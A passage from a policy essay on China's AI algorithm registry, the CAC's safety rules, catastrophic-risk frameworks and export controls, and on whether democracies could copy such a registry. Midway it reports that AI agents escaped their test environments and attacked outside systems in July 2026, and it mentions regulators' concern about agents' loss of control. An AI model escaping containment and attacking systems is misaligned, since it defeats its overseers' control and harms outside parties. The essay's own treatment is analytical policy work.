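None of the four sets of rules requires companies to include tests for loss of control, biological weapons or hacking ability in their filings. The 2026 safety assessment covers training data, users in crisis, children, elderly people and complaints. It also applies when a service might endanger national security. Officials could use that clause to ask about weapons or cyberattacks, but the rules do not require them to. The pass marks that Sheehan describes concern objectionable content.

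The CAC does not publish the security self-assessments, which Sheehan and Du thought might cover the misuse of generative models. It also hasn't said what officials test before a release, although every insider who spoke to Bit Wise expected them to put content first.

Chinese policy documents outside the registry address catastrophic risk. An influential standards body published the *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* in September 2025. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found that the framework showed growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models, alongside the usual attention to content. According to China Daily, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory wrote in a commentary on the CAC's website that the framework was meant to protect "the long-term survival of humanity".

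In May 2026 the CAC and two other agencies named "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents and told developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour, as Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* reports. China has also begun to draft a compulsory safety standard for agents, so binding measures may follow. On 1 September a senior CAC official, Wang Lihong, warned about frontier models that escape their test environments and attack outside systems, as OpenAI's agents had done in July. The CAC takes this danger seriously, but it does not appear to have connected it to the registry it runs.

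It could do so with one more rule that refers back to the 2022 rules, for example by requiring companies to file the results of tests under the new agent standard. But the registry would still miss powerful models that companies use only for their own research, because a company has to file only when it offers a service that could influence the public. One of the models in the July attack was unreleased.

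In October 2026, China's commerce ministry started a register to collect information about AI exports, separate from the algorithm registry. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) describes a draft list that would ban the export of 14 technologies and require licences for 26 more, many of them connected with AI. Until the list is final, exporters must register their deals in advance, which ChinaTalk thinks will help Beijing decide what to license. Supporters of the capacity argument recommend this order, collecting information before deciding what to restrict. But the ministry is concerned with exports, and ChinaTalk says the list has mainly given China economic leverage over other countries.

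Chinese officials have reused the algorithm registry, a modest measure, several times for content control, but they have not yet used it to address catastrophic risk.

### Could a democracy do the same?

The CAC has led this work throughout, under the same ruling party. In the United States, mandatory federal reporting on frontier AI ended after one survey, when the presidency changed hands. Legislatures can also undo an agency's work, as Congress did when it postponed the methane charge.

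The courts are the biggest difference between China and the United States when a registry turns into an approval system. China's 2022 rules say that regulators shall accept a complete filing, but according to Sheehan, they held back filings for models they considered unsafe. An American company treated this way would have a strong case that the agency had claimed a power the law didn't give it. The EPA lost its asbestos ban in court even though the law did allow bans.

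Chinese regulators sometimes yield to pressure. Tencent's research institute promoted the neutral term "deep synthesis" in place of "deepfakes", and the CAC adopted it. The final generative AI rules were milder than the draft, and in August 2024 the head of the CAC promised to make large model registration cheaper for companies. But companies mostly lack an independent body that can overrule the agency's decisions.

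Democracies could copy China's use of one filing system for several laws. A legislature that later wants to know about dangerous capabilities could add a question to an existing form, and companies would already know where to send the answer. New York's new AI office can write rules, so it may be able to add some of these questions without another vote by the legislature. California's registry would need more work because it lists AI auditors, not models.

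China's move from filing to approval is a poorer example to follow. It supports the fear, common among opponents of AI regulation, that a harmless list will become a permit system without a vote. If the sponsors of a democratic registry cite China as a success, they may lose the companies and legislators whose support made the registry possible. The sponsors could reassure these supporters with a clause that bars officials from refusing a complete entry, but a later legislature would then have to vote before officials could use the registry to stop a dangerous model.
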